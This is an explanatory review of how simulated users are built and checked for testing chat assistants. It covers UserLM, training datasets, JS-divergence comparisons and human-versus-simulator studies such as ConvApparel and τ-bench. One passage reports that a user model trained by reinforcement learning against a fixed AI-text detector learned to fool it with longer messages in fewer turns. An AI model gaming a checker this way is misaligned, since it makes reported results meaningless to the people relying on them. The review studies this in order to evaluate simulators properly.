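2. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 instructions, each with examples quoted from that person. For instance, an instruction to repeat words for emphasis came with the phrase "the most the most famous food".
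3. They added details such as age and education, which GPT-4o extracted from what people said about themselves or which the software inferred.

This produced 7,275 profiles. During a simulation, the prompt has separate parts for the task, which determines what the user says, and the profile, which determines how the user says it. The profile takes priority. The examples show the model how far to take each habit, and without them it can exaggerate the habits.

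To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate the users in 600 real conversations, with and without a profile. Another instance of GPT-4o compared each simulation with the original on five aspects of behaviour. Without a profile, four aspects (personality and emotion, writing style, how the user shared information, and pacing) each matched only 6–8% of the time. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time, which raised the overall figure to 24.2%. With profiles, the overall figure was 45.3%, but the four weaker aspects still averaged only 33%, with writing style at 26%.

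These gains are probably somewhat too high. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile drew at least partly on the conversation that the judge used for comparison. The researchers removed examples quoted from that conversation, but they kept the instructions GPT-4o had derived from it. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played both the user and the assistant, and judged the results. The test shows that a profile can help a simulation reproduce some of a person's style, but it is weaker evidence of how well the profile would predict that person's next conversation.

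On τ-bench, adding profiles to plain task instructions lowered the assistant's success by an average of 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. Zhu and colleagues interpret this drop as the friction that real users bring. But when they repeated the runs with profiles assigned to different tasks, results for the same simulator model varied by an average of 8.0 points in the airline tasks and 5.9 in retail, so the average drop is too small to support a firm conclusion.

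In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel two reservations and leave everyone else's alone. With a terse profile, the simulated user told the assistant to go ahead with the reservations "as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. A hurried person could easily write that, but the prompt also told the simulated user to put style first, so the prompt may have caused the missing detail. Giving the same task to people who write tersely is one way to find out.

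### Training a model on users' messages

Profiles still rely on an assistant model to do the acting. UserLM avoids this by reversing the roles in recorded conversations: where an assistant learns to write the next reply, UserLM learns to write the next user message. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes the procedure:

1. Start with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and remove near-duplicates, leaving 384,336. One template had appeared in 81,196 conversations and would have taught the model to imitate a script.
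2. Have GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, without the details. This summary becomes the goal.
3. Turn each conversation into training examples. Each example contains the goal and everything said up to some point, and the model has to predict the user's next message.
4. After the assistant's last reply, make the correct prediction a special marker that ends the conversation.

If the goal is $g$, the user's messages are $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and the assistant's replies are $a_1, \dots, a_K$, training minimises

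$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P(u_t \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $u_{K+1}$ is the end marker. The sum grows whenever the model gives a low probability to what the user did next, including leaving.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) gives an example from models they trained the same way. The user wants to convert a website into a PDF and opens with a slightly garbled request. The assistant explains the steps. The user asks whether the assistant can do it for them, the assistant apologises that it can't, and the user leaves. A prompted simulator would probably have thanked the assistant and asked a follow-up question.

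The team started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. A commercial detector of AI writing gave the resulting messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 57% when training started from an assistant model.

*Flipping the Dialogue* compares the larger version of UserLM, with eight billion parameters, to prompted models on several tests:

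| Test | UserLM | GPT-4o | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Doesn't start answering its own question when the assistant asks it to | 94.0% | 38.9% | Not measured |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 94.7% | 71.0% | Not measured |
| Stops where the real user stopped (F1 score) | 63.5 | 1.4 | – |
| Detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 80.2% | 3.3% | 90.2% |

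The F1 score combines the share of the model's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it caught. GPT-4o's near-zero score means it hardly ever stopped.

In the test of role adherence, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave the answer, slipping back into the assistant's role. This is a fault in a simulator meant to need help, but some people who ask a quiz question do know the answer, so real users might not get a perfect score either. The results on variety and stopping are stronger evidence because they compare the models with real users.

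### Whether a lower score means a more realistic user

The best-known result for UserLM comes from a test in which simulated users brought 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, with each task run ten times. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. *Flipping the Dialogue* presents the lower figure as the more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people.

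The experiment doesn't establish this, because no people attempted the tasks. An assistant's score can fall because the simulated user is realistically difficult or because it simulates real users badly. For example, a simulator that typed random letters would reduce the score to zero.

The results by task suggest that much of the fall came from UserLM leaving out parts of the task. On the maths problems, the assistant's success rate fell from 85% to 46%. Solving those problems required every fragment, but UserLM conveyed only 76.5% of the fragments on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. UserLM therefore stated the whole problem in at most 76.5% of its maths conversations, and probably in far fewer. In the rest, even a perfect assistant would have had to guess. The overall averages imply that maths made up about a third of the tasks, but it accounts for roughly 70% of the fall.

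Programming is a fairer comparison because the two simulators conveyed similar shares of the fragments, 76.6% for UserLM and 79.1% for GPT-4o. The assistant's success rate was 70% with GPT-4o and 63% with UserLM. But UserLM added demands of its own in 45.5% of these conversations, and GPT-4o in 1.1%. Some only added harmless examples, while others required a particular function name or ruled out built-in functions. Real users add requirements too, but they presumably want the program they asked for. The tests here checked the original task, so an assistant could fail because it followed an invented demand.

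UserLM also ran under restrictions that changed its behaviour. The team blocked the end marker, stopped messages from opening with "I", "You" or "Here", and discarded any message that repeated an earlier one or copied the goal. It also discarded messages shorter than three words or longer than 25, because long ones tended to give away the whole problem. These measures made the conversations usable, and Microsoft recommends them to others who use the model. But training was supposed to teach the model when users stop and how much they say at once, and the restrictions remove both behaviours.

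The 17-point fall is good evidence that an assistant's score depends on who plays the user, but it doesn't show that the real rate is near 57%.

Later work by Gul and colleagues supports this reading. They call a simulated conversation valid if it has no obvious faults such as copying the goal, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the goal, and passes as human-written with at least one of three detectors. Only 13.0% of UserLM's conversations passed, mainly because the model left out too much or didn't stop. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, at 6.7%, because it sounded artificial. Real conversations passed 80.2% of the time, but they had an advantage because the researchers had derived the goals from them.

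Their own model, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2%. It begins with the same kind of training as UserLM and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model holds whole conversations and receives a reward for each:

$$r = q\,(c + n + s).$$

Here $q$ is 0 if the conversation has an obvious fault and 1 otherwise, $c$ is the share of the goal conveyed, and $n$ is 1 if a detector classifies the simulated user as real and 0 otherwise. The stopping term $s$ is 0.2 if the simulated user ends the conversation after conveying the whole goal, −0.2 if it ends the conversation sooner, and 0 if it never does. The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the model had learned within 75 steps to pass as a real user by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

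UserLM-2.0 looks like the best available starting point for simulating ordinary chat. It produces 100 valid conversations for about 11 cents, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does worse on complicated goals, and only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when the goal had seven separate requirements. Its stopping reward also penalises ending a conversation early, so it is probably poor at simulating users who give up.

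Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0's messages easier to recognise for a detector trained specifically on them. The detector gave the messages an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4% for messages from real users. An interpretability probe trained on a mixture of UserLM-2.0's messages and real ones could pick up the same regularities as the detector.

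### How the training dataset changes the simulated user

Even a model that imitates its training data perfectly would imitate only the group of users who produced that data. WildChat's users wanted free access to a chatbot. Other public datasets come from people comparing models on a website, people who chose to share a conversation they liked, or paid workers following instructions. Suh and Chang asked how much seven such datasets differ and whether the differences carry over into models trained on them.

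The researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each dataset, hid the assistant's replies and removed giveaways such as one dataset's placeholders for names. They then used a simple classifier to identify the dataset from a language model's internal representations of the users' messages. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Differences in subject matter explain little of this. When the researchers compared datasets in pairs and matched them on topic, purpose, length and how users followed up, accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points.

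The trained user models inherit these differences. Suh and Chang trained one model on each dataset, then gave pairs of models identical goals and the same assistant. A classifier trained on the resulting conversations correctly identified which model had written the user's side 63–92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier trained only on real conversations did so 59–75% of the time, so the models had learned traits of the original users but also had quirks of their own.

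The assistant's score then depends on which dataset the builder happened to choose. The researchers used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ran five conversations per problem with each user model. Success rates for two assistants differed widely:

| Training data for the simulated user | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 |
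| WildChat-4.8M | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 |
| Arena | 13.0% | 12.4% | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 12.6% | 9.8% | 2.8 |

On the same problems, the success rate of the assistant, Qwen, varied from 9.6% to 26.8% depending on the simulated user. All of these simulated users had learned from real people. Suh and Chang attribute the spread to how they express their goals. Missing details could also contribute, as they did with UserLM, especially since the researchers used the same 25-word limit on messages.

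This is a serious problem for a frequency claim, because the choice of dataset nearly triples the estimate. Ranking claims are somewhat less affected. Qwen scored at least as well as the other assistant with every user model, and on programming tasks it scored higher with all seven. But someone who used the WildChat-1M model would conclude that the two assistants are equally good at working with users on maths, while the ShareGPT model gives Qwen a lead of ten points, with a margin of error of about four.

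Perplexity, the usual score for trained user models, doesn't resolve this. It measures how well a model predicts real user messages, with lower values being better. On each dataset's held-out messages, the model trained on that dataset scored best. The lowest of these scores, 4.53, came from the model trained on paid workers, which scored worst on each of the other six datasets. Its low score may mean that paid workers write predictable messages.

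### What training on real users guarantees

Training a simulator on data from real users seems to capture something that prompting misses. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against a user model built from WildChat beat the original in 58% of comparisons, while the one trained against a prompted simulator won 51%, which is no detectable improvement. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, likewise found that simulators built from human data outperformed a prompted one, although none was fully realistic.

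A simulated user used for training only has to expose the assistant to useful kinds of difficulty, but one used in a benchmark has to present them in the right proportions. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether scores with their trained user model matched scores with people.

Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of messages that one group of people wrote to the assistants they had at the time, and to end conversations where they did. It doesn't ensure that the model conveys a goal in full, that it reacts to a newer assistant as people would, or that those people resemble the builder's users. A shop's customers, for example, may have little in common with people who tried a free chatbot in 2023.

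Suh and Chang found that the more easily a classifier separates two datasets, the worse a user model trained on one predicts the other, with a correlation of at least 0.8. Before training a user model, a shop with a few thousand real support chats could therefore train a classifier to distinguish them from each public dataset, and start with the dataset it most often confuses with the shop's chats. Such a classifier can also pick individual conversations that resemble the shop's own. In one of Suh and Chang's tests, 20,000 conversations chosen this way produced a better user model than 40,000 chosen at random. For the final evaluation, the shop should run user models trained on at least two datasets and report all the scores. If the scores rank the assistants differently, the shop needs real customers to decide which is better.

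## Comparing simulated conversations with human ones

A builder can measure a simulated user's behavioural gap by comparing its conversations with a human reference set. For a fair comparison, the two sets should differ in little besides who writes the user's messages, so both need the same goals, assistant and length limit. Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions, so readers have to consider what else could have caused a difference.

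Six features are worth comparing in almost any dataset:

| Feature | A simple measure |
|---|---|
| Wording | Share of distinct words in a passage of fixed length; words and phrases that one set overuses |
| Length | Words per message and messages per conversation |
| Dialogue acts (what a message does, such as ask, correct or thank) | Share of messages that contain each act |
| Disclosure of information | Share of the goal's details revealed by each turn |
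| Reaction to errors | How often the user objects, rephrases or leaves after a mistake |
| Variety across users | Share of conversations that follow each pattern of behaviour |

A simulated user can ruin a test by disclosing the answer, even if the conversation otherwise looks right. In tests of recommender systems, the simulated user is often given a target item, and the assistant scores by recommending that item. Zhu, Huang and Sang reported in 2024 that simulated users revealed the target item, and *ConvApparel* cites such leakage as a cause of inflated results. A message that names the item can still sound human, so comparing style wouldn't catch the problem.

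### Comparing features one at a time

If a human conversation and a simulated one have the same goal, the builder can subtract one measurement from the other. With $n$ such pairs, where $x_i$ is the human measurement and $y_i$ the simulated one, the average difference is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i).$$

Pairing simulated and human conversations that have the same goal removes the variation that comes from the goals. For example, planning a long trip takes more messages than choosing a birthday present, whether a human or a simulator writes them.

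Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared human and simulated users on a larger scale but did not pair individual conversations. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a new skill. GPT-4o classified most of the behaviour, and its labels matched human checks at least 89% of the time.

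| Measure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per user message | 178 | 37 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Polite in tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| No feedback on the assistant's answers | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Formal language | 77.9% | 49.8% |
| Specificity of questions (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.70 |
| Dependence on earlier messages (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.44 |

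The simulated users praised the answers and promised to act on them in nearly every conversation, while most human users took what they needed without doing either.

The conditions differed considerably, although Wang and colleagues describe them as nearly identical. The people had 79 different tasks and the simulated users had 22. The simulated users always talked to a GPT model, while the people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The assistants' replies averaged 1,308 tokens per turn with people and 496 with simulated users. A much longer reply gives the user more to refer back to, so part of the difference in dependence on earlier messages could come from the assistant.

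The human conversations can partly test whether the choice of assistant model explains the differences between people and simulated users. People gave no feedback in 76.5% of conversations with GPT models and 68.6% of those with other models, a difference of eight percentage points, compared with 71 between people and simulated users. Their average specificity was 3.75 with GPT models and 3.67 with the others. Restricting the comparison to GPT models makes the gaps between people and simulated users slightly larger on both measures. The extreme politeness and praise almost certainly come from the simulated users, but the cause of the small differences on the five-point scales is less certain because the tasks also differed.

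Comparisons of satisfaction are even weaker because participants rated their own conversations, while outside annotators rated the simulated ones. In *ConvApparel*, outside raters' satisfaction scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of their own conversations (Kendall's τ = 0.155, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). A model judge's scores correlated about as weakly with people's own ratings (0.165), although they agreed fairly well with the outside raters' scores.

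### Asking whether a person wrote it

A builder can also ask a judge which user seems human, instead of choosing features in advance. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six simulators on 795 conversations from four public datasets. Each simulated user received a summary of a real user's goal and manner. The assistant could see the original conversation, which kept the new one on the same course. A model judge then rated how closely the simulated user resembled the original one, chose which of the two seemed more human, and judged the simulated user alone against written criteria.

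To check the judge, the benchmark includes a human–human control that compares a real conversation with itself. The similarity rating should be 1, and neither copy should win more than half the time. A judge that fails this check is unreliable. But the control doesn't show how similar the judge would rate conversations from two different people with the same goal. On one dataset, GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.554, and a second person might have scored no higher. Measuring this would require conversations from at least two people per goal.

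Hathidara and colleagues propose rescaling win rates in the pairwise test so that 0 corresponds to a simulated conversation compared with itself and 1 to a human conversation compared with itself. Both controls should give a win rate of 0.5, so the raw win rates are safer to use than the rescaled ones, which are divided by the near-zero difference between the controls.

Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Different judges gave the same GPT-4o simulator average similarity ratings between about 0.45 and 0.81, and the highest came from GPT-4o itself. In the pairwise test, some judges favoured the simulated user and others the real one. Claude 4 Sonnet, the main judge, agreed moderately well with human annotators, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for pairwise choices.

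A simulated user's win rate can rise even as it becomes less similar to real users. When Hathidara and colleagues replaced the full description of the goal with a short topic, Claude's win rate against real users on a dataset of search questions rose from 62% to 84%, while its similarity to them fell from 0.213 to 0.189. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the win rate would be 50%. At 84%, the judge could usually tell them apart but mistook the simulated user for the real one, presumably because the imitation was closer to how it expected people to write.

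Simulators can also be judged realistic even when their vocabulary differs from that of real users. The benchmark measures variety of wording partly by moving a 50-word window through the user's text and averaging the share of distinct words, expressed in standard deviations from the human average. Claude and Gemini scored best for realism on every dataset, but on a dataset of clarifying questions, all the general-purpose simulators used less varied language than people. The human texts in that dataset were very short, which makes the measure less reliable.

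Training a classifier on labelled examples gives a much stricter test. *ConvApparel* compared 4,146 human shopping conversations with 3,549 from three simulators: a prompted one, one that saw similar human conversations in its prompt, and one fine-tuned on human conversations. A model judge correctly told human from simulated conversations 57% of the time before training and 99% after. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words reached 92%, so wording alone was usually enough to tell them apart.

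A classifier learns patterns specific to the simulators in its training data. One trained to recognise the prompted simulator did so perfectly but caught only 4.1% of conversations from the fine-tuned simulator, giving them an average 96% chance of being human. Passing a ready-made detector is therefore weak evidence of realism, and a builder should train one on the simulator under test. Even then, 99% accuracy shows that simulated and human conversations differ, but not that the difference affects the assistant's score.

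### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

Work on individual features goes back at least to Ivey and colleagues' *Real or Robotic?* (2024), which found consistent differences in how models and people write. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, asked instead whether simulated users behave in as many different ways as real ones, and in the same proportions. Their method has six steps:

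1. Take 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, each with a summary of the user's goal.
2. Give each goal to a simulated user, and have it talk to one fixed assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every conversation under six headings, without naming the topic. Four cover how the user makes requests, responds to answers, gives background information, and communicates (tone, length and manners). The other two describe each message's dialogue acts, using two standard schemes.
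4. Convert each description into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places similar descriptions close together.
5. Pool the real and simulated embeddings, and sort them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
6. Work out what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones fall into each cluster, and compare the two sets of shares.

Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a forward and a backward version:

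$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \text{KL}(Q \parallel P) = \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Forward KL is large when simulated users rarely do things that real users often do. Backward KL is large when simulated users often do things that real users rarely do.

For example, suppose customers with two items to exchange behave in one of three ways. Half of real customers list both items at once, 30% mention the second when the assistant asks, and 20% raise it only after the first exchange has gone through. Among simulated customers the shares are 80%, 18% and 2%. Then

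$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.18} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.02} \approx -0.235 + 0.153 + 0.461 \approx 0.38,$$

$$\text{KL}(Q \parallel P) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.18\ln\frac{0.18}{0.3} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.2} \approx 0.376 - 0.092 - 0.046 \approx 0.24.$$

The largest contribution to forward KL comes from the late second request, which is ten times rarer in the simulation. If no simulated customer ever did this, forward KL would be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids that by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

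$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \parallel M).$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. In the example it is about 0.07.

Mehri and colleagues measured 24 simulators this way, 22 of them prompted and two trained. For a real-user floor, they matched each WildChat conversation with another that had a similar goal, and compared the two groups. A selection of the JS divergences shows how far the simulators are from it:

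| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users (the floor) | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | .247 | .531 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | .349 | .411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | .613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

The best result on coding is about nine times the floor, and the best on writing is about 20 times. UserLM leads on writing, but its lead is probably inflated because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini is next best.

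The floor is roughly what chance would produce. Two samples of $n$ conversations from the same population, sorted into $k$ clusters, have an expected JS divergence of about $(k-1)/4n$, provided the clusters aren't too small. For 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations per group, that is 0.025, so the two groups of real users were about as similar as this method could show. With only 500 conversations per group, the same formula gives 0.25, as large as Gemini's entire gap. A builder with a small reference set should use far fewer clusters and calculate a floor for that sample size.

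For Gemini on coding, the published forward KL is .260, backward KL is .256 and JS is .246. JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values, which here is .129, so the KL figures must come from altered shares. The likely reason is smoothing, which prevents empty clusters from making KL infinite. Mehri and colleagues use a smoothing constant of 1/500, and adding that to every share would make both distributions much more even. Their KL figures can still help rank simulators, but they aren't comparable with unsmoothed values like the 0.38 in the example.

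### How far to trust the clusters

To check that the clusters were meaningful, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, while guessing would succeed a third of the time. The ranking of simulators changed little with other embedding models, clustering methods or numbers of clusters.

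The ranking changes if the method skips the descriptions. When the researchers embedded the raw coding conversations instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from 16th place to second and UserLM-8b from seventh to last. All the gaps were also much smaller, and GPT-5.4's fell from .248 to .054. Mehri and colleagues argue that raw text mostly reflects the subject, which the goals had already made the same. That is a good reason to prefer the descriptions, but the size of the gap, and to some extent the ranking, then depends on what the describing model includes.

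The results for separate headings are more useful than the overall score for improving a simulator. On coding, Gemini was fairly close to real users in how it made requests (.126, with a floor of .039) but far from them in communication style (.550, with a floor of .028). UserLM did better on style, at .356. UserLM's .505 on one of the two dialogue-act schemes is less bad than it looks, because even the two groups of real users differed by .321. A floor calculated for the overall score wouldn't have shown this.

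Mehri and colleagues also looked at which clusters contained mostly real or mostly simulated conversations. On coding, Gemini simulated too few terse, businesslike users and too many friendly ones who greeted and thanked the assistant. Typical terms for the clusters missing from the simulations include "did respond", "evaluation occurred" and "needs ends". These look like sentence fragments about users who did not respond and gave no evaluation, so one missing type may be the user who sends a single message and leaves.

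Part of that gap may come from the prompt rather than the models. The prompt told simulated users to split information across turns and not to give everything at the start, which rules out a complete request in one message. A builder could easily test for this effect by changing the instruction.

Mixing simulators can narrow the gap with real users, since different simulators miss different behaviour. Choosing at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the gap on coding from .246 to .226. The improvement is small because most simulators resemble one another. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the JS divergence was below .10, much less than between any simulator and real users. Two simulators that give the same result are therefore not independent evidence that real users would give it too.

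### Whether the assistant causes part of the gap

WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Mehri and colleagues' simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. Real people would also have behaved somewhat differently with Qwen, if only because they would have been responding to different answers. The real-user floor doesn't measure this effect, because both of its groups came from WildChat.

All the simulators talked to the same assistant, so the assistant can't explain the differences between them. It also probably can't account for a gap much larger than the smallest one observed, unless its effect cancels some simulators' own faults. It could still cause a substantial part of Gemini's .246 gap.

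How much the choice of assistant matters probably varies by feature. Greetings and praise seem to depend mainly on who writes the user's messages, judging by Wang and colleagues' figures. Corrections and follow-up questions depend more on what the assistant got wrong. Hathidara and colleagues found that swapping between three assistants barely changed how realistic the simulated users were judged to be, but this was a weak test because the assistants had to follow the course of the original conversation.

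A builder can avoid the problem by recruiting people to talk to the same assistant that the simulated users talk to. With old recordings, the best alternative is to analyse the opening messages separately. Users write those before the assistant has replied, so the assistant can't have caused any difference between the simulated and human ones.

### Reactions to a deliberately bad assistant

A simulated user may behave like real users with one assistant but not with a different one. *ConvApparel* examined this by having 897 paid participants shop for clothes. The software sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one, without telling participants which they had. The bad assistant misread keywords, asked tangential questions, offered irrelevant facts and had a worse product search.

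People reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38). They also accepted its recommendations somewhat less often, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then had simulated users talk to the bad assistant. The two simulators that drew on human data had seen only conversations with the good assistant. For each feature, the study reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions for people and simulated users. A KS of 0.87 for conversation length means that, at some number of turns, the share of conversations that have ended differs by 87 percentage points between the two groups.

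| Difference from people with the bad assistant (KS) | Prompted | Shown human examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | .872 | .649 | .436 |
| Number of user's words | .755 | .557 | .154 |
| Stating preferences | .838 | .500 | .243 |
| Accepting recommendations | .201 | .102 | .015 |
| Rejecting recommendations | .115 | .028 | .088 |
| Greeting or thanking | .068 | .147 | .177 |

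For comparison, two random groups of 300 human conversations with the good assistant differed by at most .095 on any feature. Because this compares different people, it is a real human–human control, which MirrorBench lacks.

Simulators built from human data kept their advantage on most features. Google's summary of *ConvApparel* describes the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient, even though its instructions allowed it to end the conversation if annoyed. This is a serious fault when testing assistants, because it would hide the effects of bad service on real users.

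But the table measures how closely simulated users resemble people who had the bad assistant, which isn't quite the same as how they react to it. Suppose a simulated user showed frustration of 0.16 with every assistant. It would match people perfectly in the bad condition without reacting at all. A direct test compares the changes:

$$(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}}) - (h_{\text{bad}} - h_{\text{good}}),$$

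where $s$ is the simulated average and $h$ the human one. The result is 0 if simulated users react as strongly as people, negative if their frustration rises too little, and positive if it rises too much. The measurements on both sides should come from the same judge, because the model judge in this study exaggerated the difference between the two assistants compared with people's own reports.

A fine-tuned simulator trained on conversations with both assistants matched people in the bad condition less closely on eight of 11 features than the one trained without the bad assistant's conversations. On number of turns, its KS statistic was .673, compared with .436 for the other simulator. Relevant examples shouldn't normally make a simulator worse, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Repeating the training a few times would show how much.

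The experiment also covers only one kind of bad assistant, and people might respond differently to one that is rude, slow or confidently wrong. *ConvApparel*'s design is easy to reuse, and *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a second shopping dataset that follows the same protocol. A shop could adapt the design by giving its support assistant an outdated catalogue and checking whether simulated customers complain, correct it or leave as often as recruited people do.

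### Realistic transcripts from an unrepresentative set

A simulated dataset can be poor even if every conversation in it seems fine when read on its own. In the example with two exchanges, every simulated customer does something that real customers do, but only 2% raise the second item late, compared with 20% of real customers. A reviewer who read 20 of the simulated conversations would have about a 67% chance of seeing no late requests, and would have no particular reason to notice that they were missing.

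Suppose the assistant fails 40% of customers who raise the second item late and 5% of everyone else. Its failure rate is 12% with real customers and 5.7% with simulated ones. Making each message sound more natural would not change this gap.

Averages can hide the same fault. If half of real users write 10 words per message and the other half write 60, the average is 35. A simulator that always writes 35 words matches that average while imitating neither group. Comparing the full distributions, as the KS statistic does, would reveal the problem, but pooling different tasks can hide it again. Wang and colleagues concluded that simulated users and people explore a plan in similar ways, usually covering many aspects briefly before going into detail. That was broadly true in three of their scenarios, but in gift planning, 55% of simulated users never went into detail, compared with 6% of people.

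A builder should compare how often each behaviour occurs in simulated and human conversations within each type of task. They should also read some human conversations from the clusters where simulated users are scarce to see what kind of user the simulator is missing, since a single divergence score can't show this.

Even this comparison can't detect users missing from the simulation if they are also missing from the human reference set. Mehri and colleagues' reference set, for instance, contained only English conversations from a site that probably attracted many software developers.

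## Testing whether scores from simulated users hold for real users

A builder can't infer from even a large behavioural gap how much an assistant's score would change with real users. Measuring that change, the outcome gap, requires real and simulated users to do the same tasks with the same assistant, and the same grader to score both sets of conversations. Two customer service studies that did this found that simulated users give misleading scores. A third study, of tutoring and writing, found that simulated users rank assistants much as real users do.

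### People in the customer's role

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. They formed three groups, and each group covered all the tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Then 31 models played the customer in the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

GPT-4o, one of those models, wrote three words or fewer in only 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% for people. It used polite words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, while people used them in 15.3% of theirs. In one task, the customer Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and mentioned that it couldn't remember the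 order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

Zhou and colleagues turn each such pair of figures into a score with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a behaviour has rate $M$ for the model and $H$ for people,

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For politeness this is $100 \times 30.6/64.3$, or about 48, and for short messages it is about 7. A score of 100 means that the rates are equal. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67 whether the behaviour is common or rare. When a behaviour is rare, even a small difference in rates can therefore lower the score a lot. In a smaller test, people asked for clarification in only 0.8% of their messages, but the Dice score was 0 because the simulated customer never did.

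The User-Sim Index combines these scores into a number from 0 to 100 by averaging six parts: communication style, how the user gives information, clarification, reactions to errors, agreement with people's ratings of the assistant, and agreement on which tasks succeed. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people standing in for another scored 92.7. The error-reaction part is the least reliable because it counts words such as "unacceptable" in all the user's messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake.

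HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, came last with 46.9, although Mehri and colleagues found it nearly as good as the best simulator in coding conversations. A τ-bench customer has to supply the right facts and keep to a detailed goal, unlike a user in open-ended chat. HumanLM-opinion's lowest score was for how it gave information. A good result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will suit the other kind of task.

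### Matching people's scores without matching their behaviour

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models overestimated the completion rate when they played the customer. With 495 human conversations, chance could move the human figure by about four percentage points either way, so the 14-point gap is almost certainly real. But it isn't typical, because it is the largest overestimate among 31 simulators.

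All four models trained specifically to imitate people gave figures below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this, probably correctly, to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

The human figure may also be a little too high, because the team kept only conversations that passed a GPT-5 judge's check on role-playing and survey answers. One researcher reviewed 51 conversations, including 15 that the judge had rejected, and considered six of those 15 acceptable. Some of the rejected participants may have been confused in the way real customers are.

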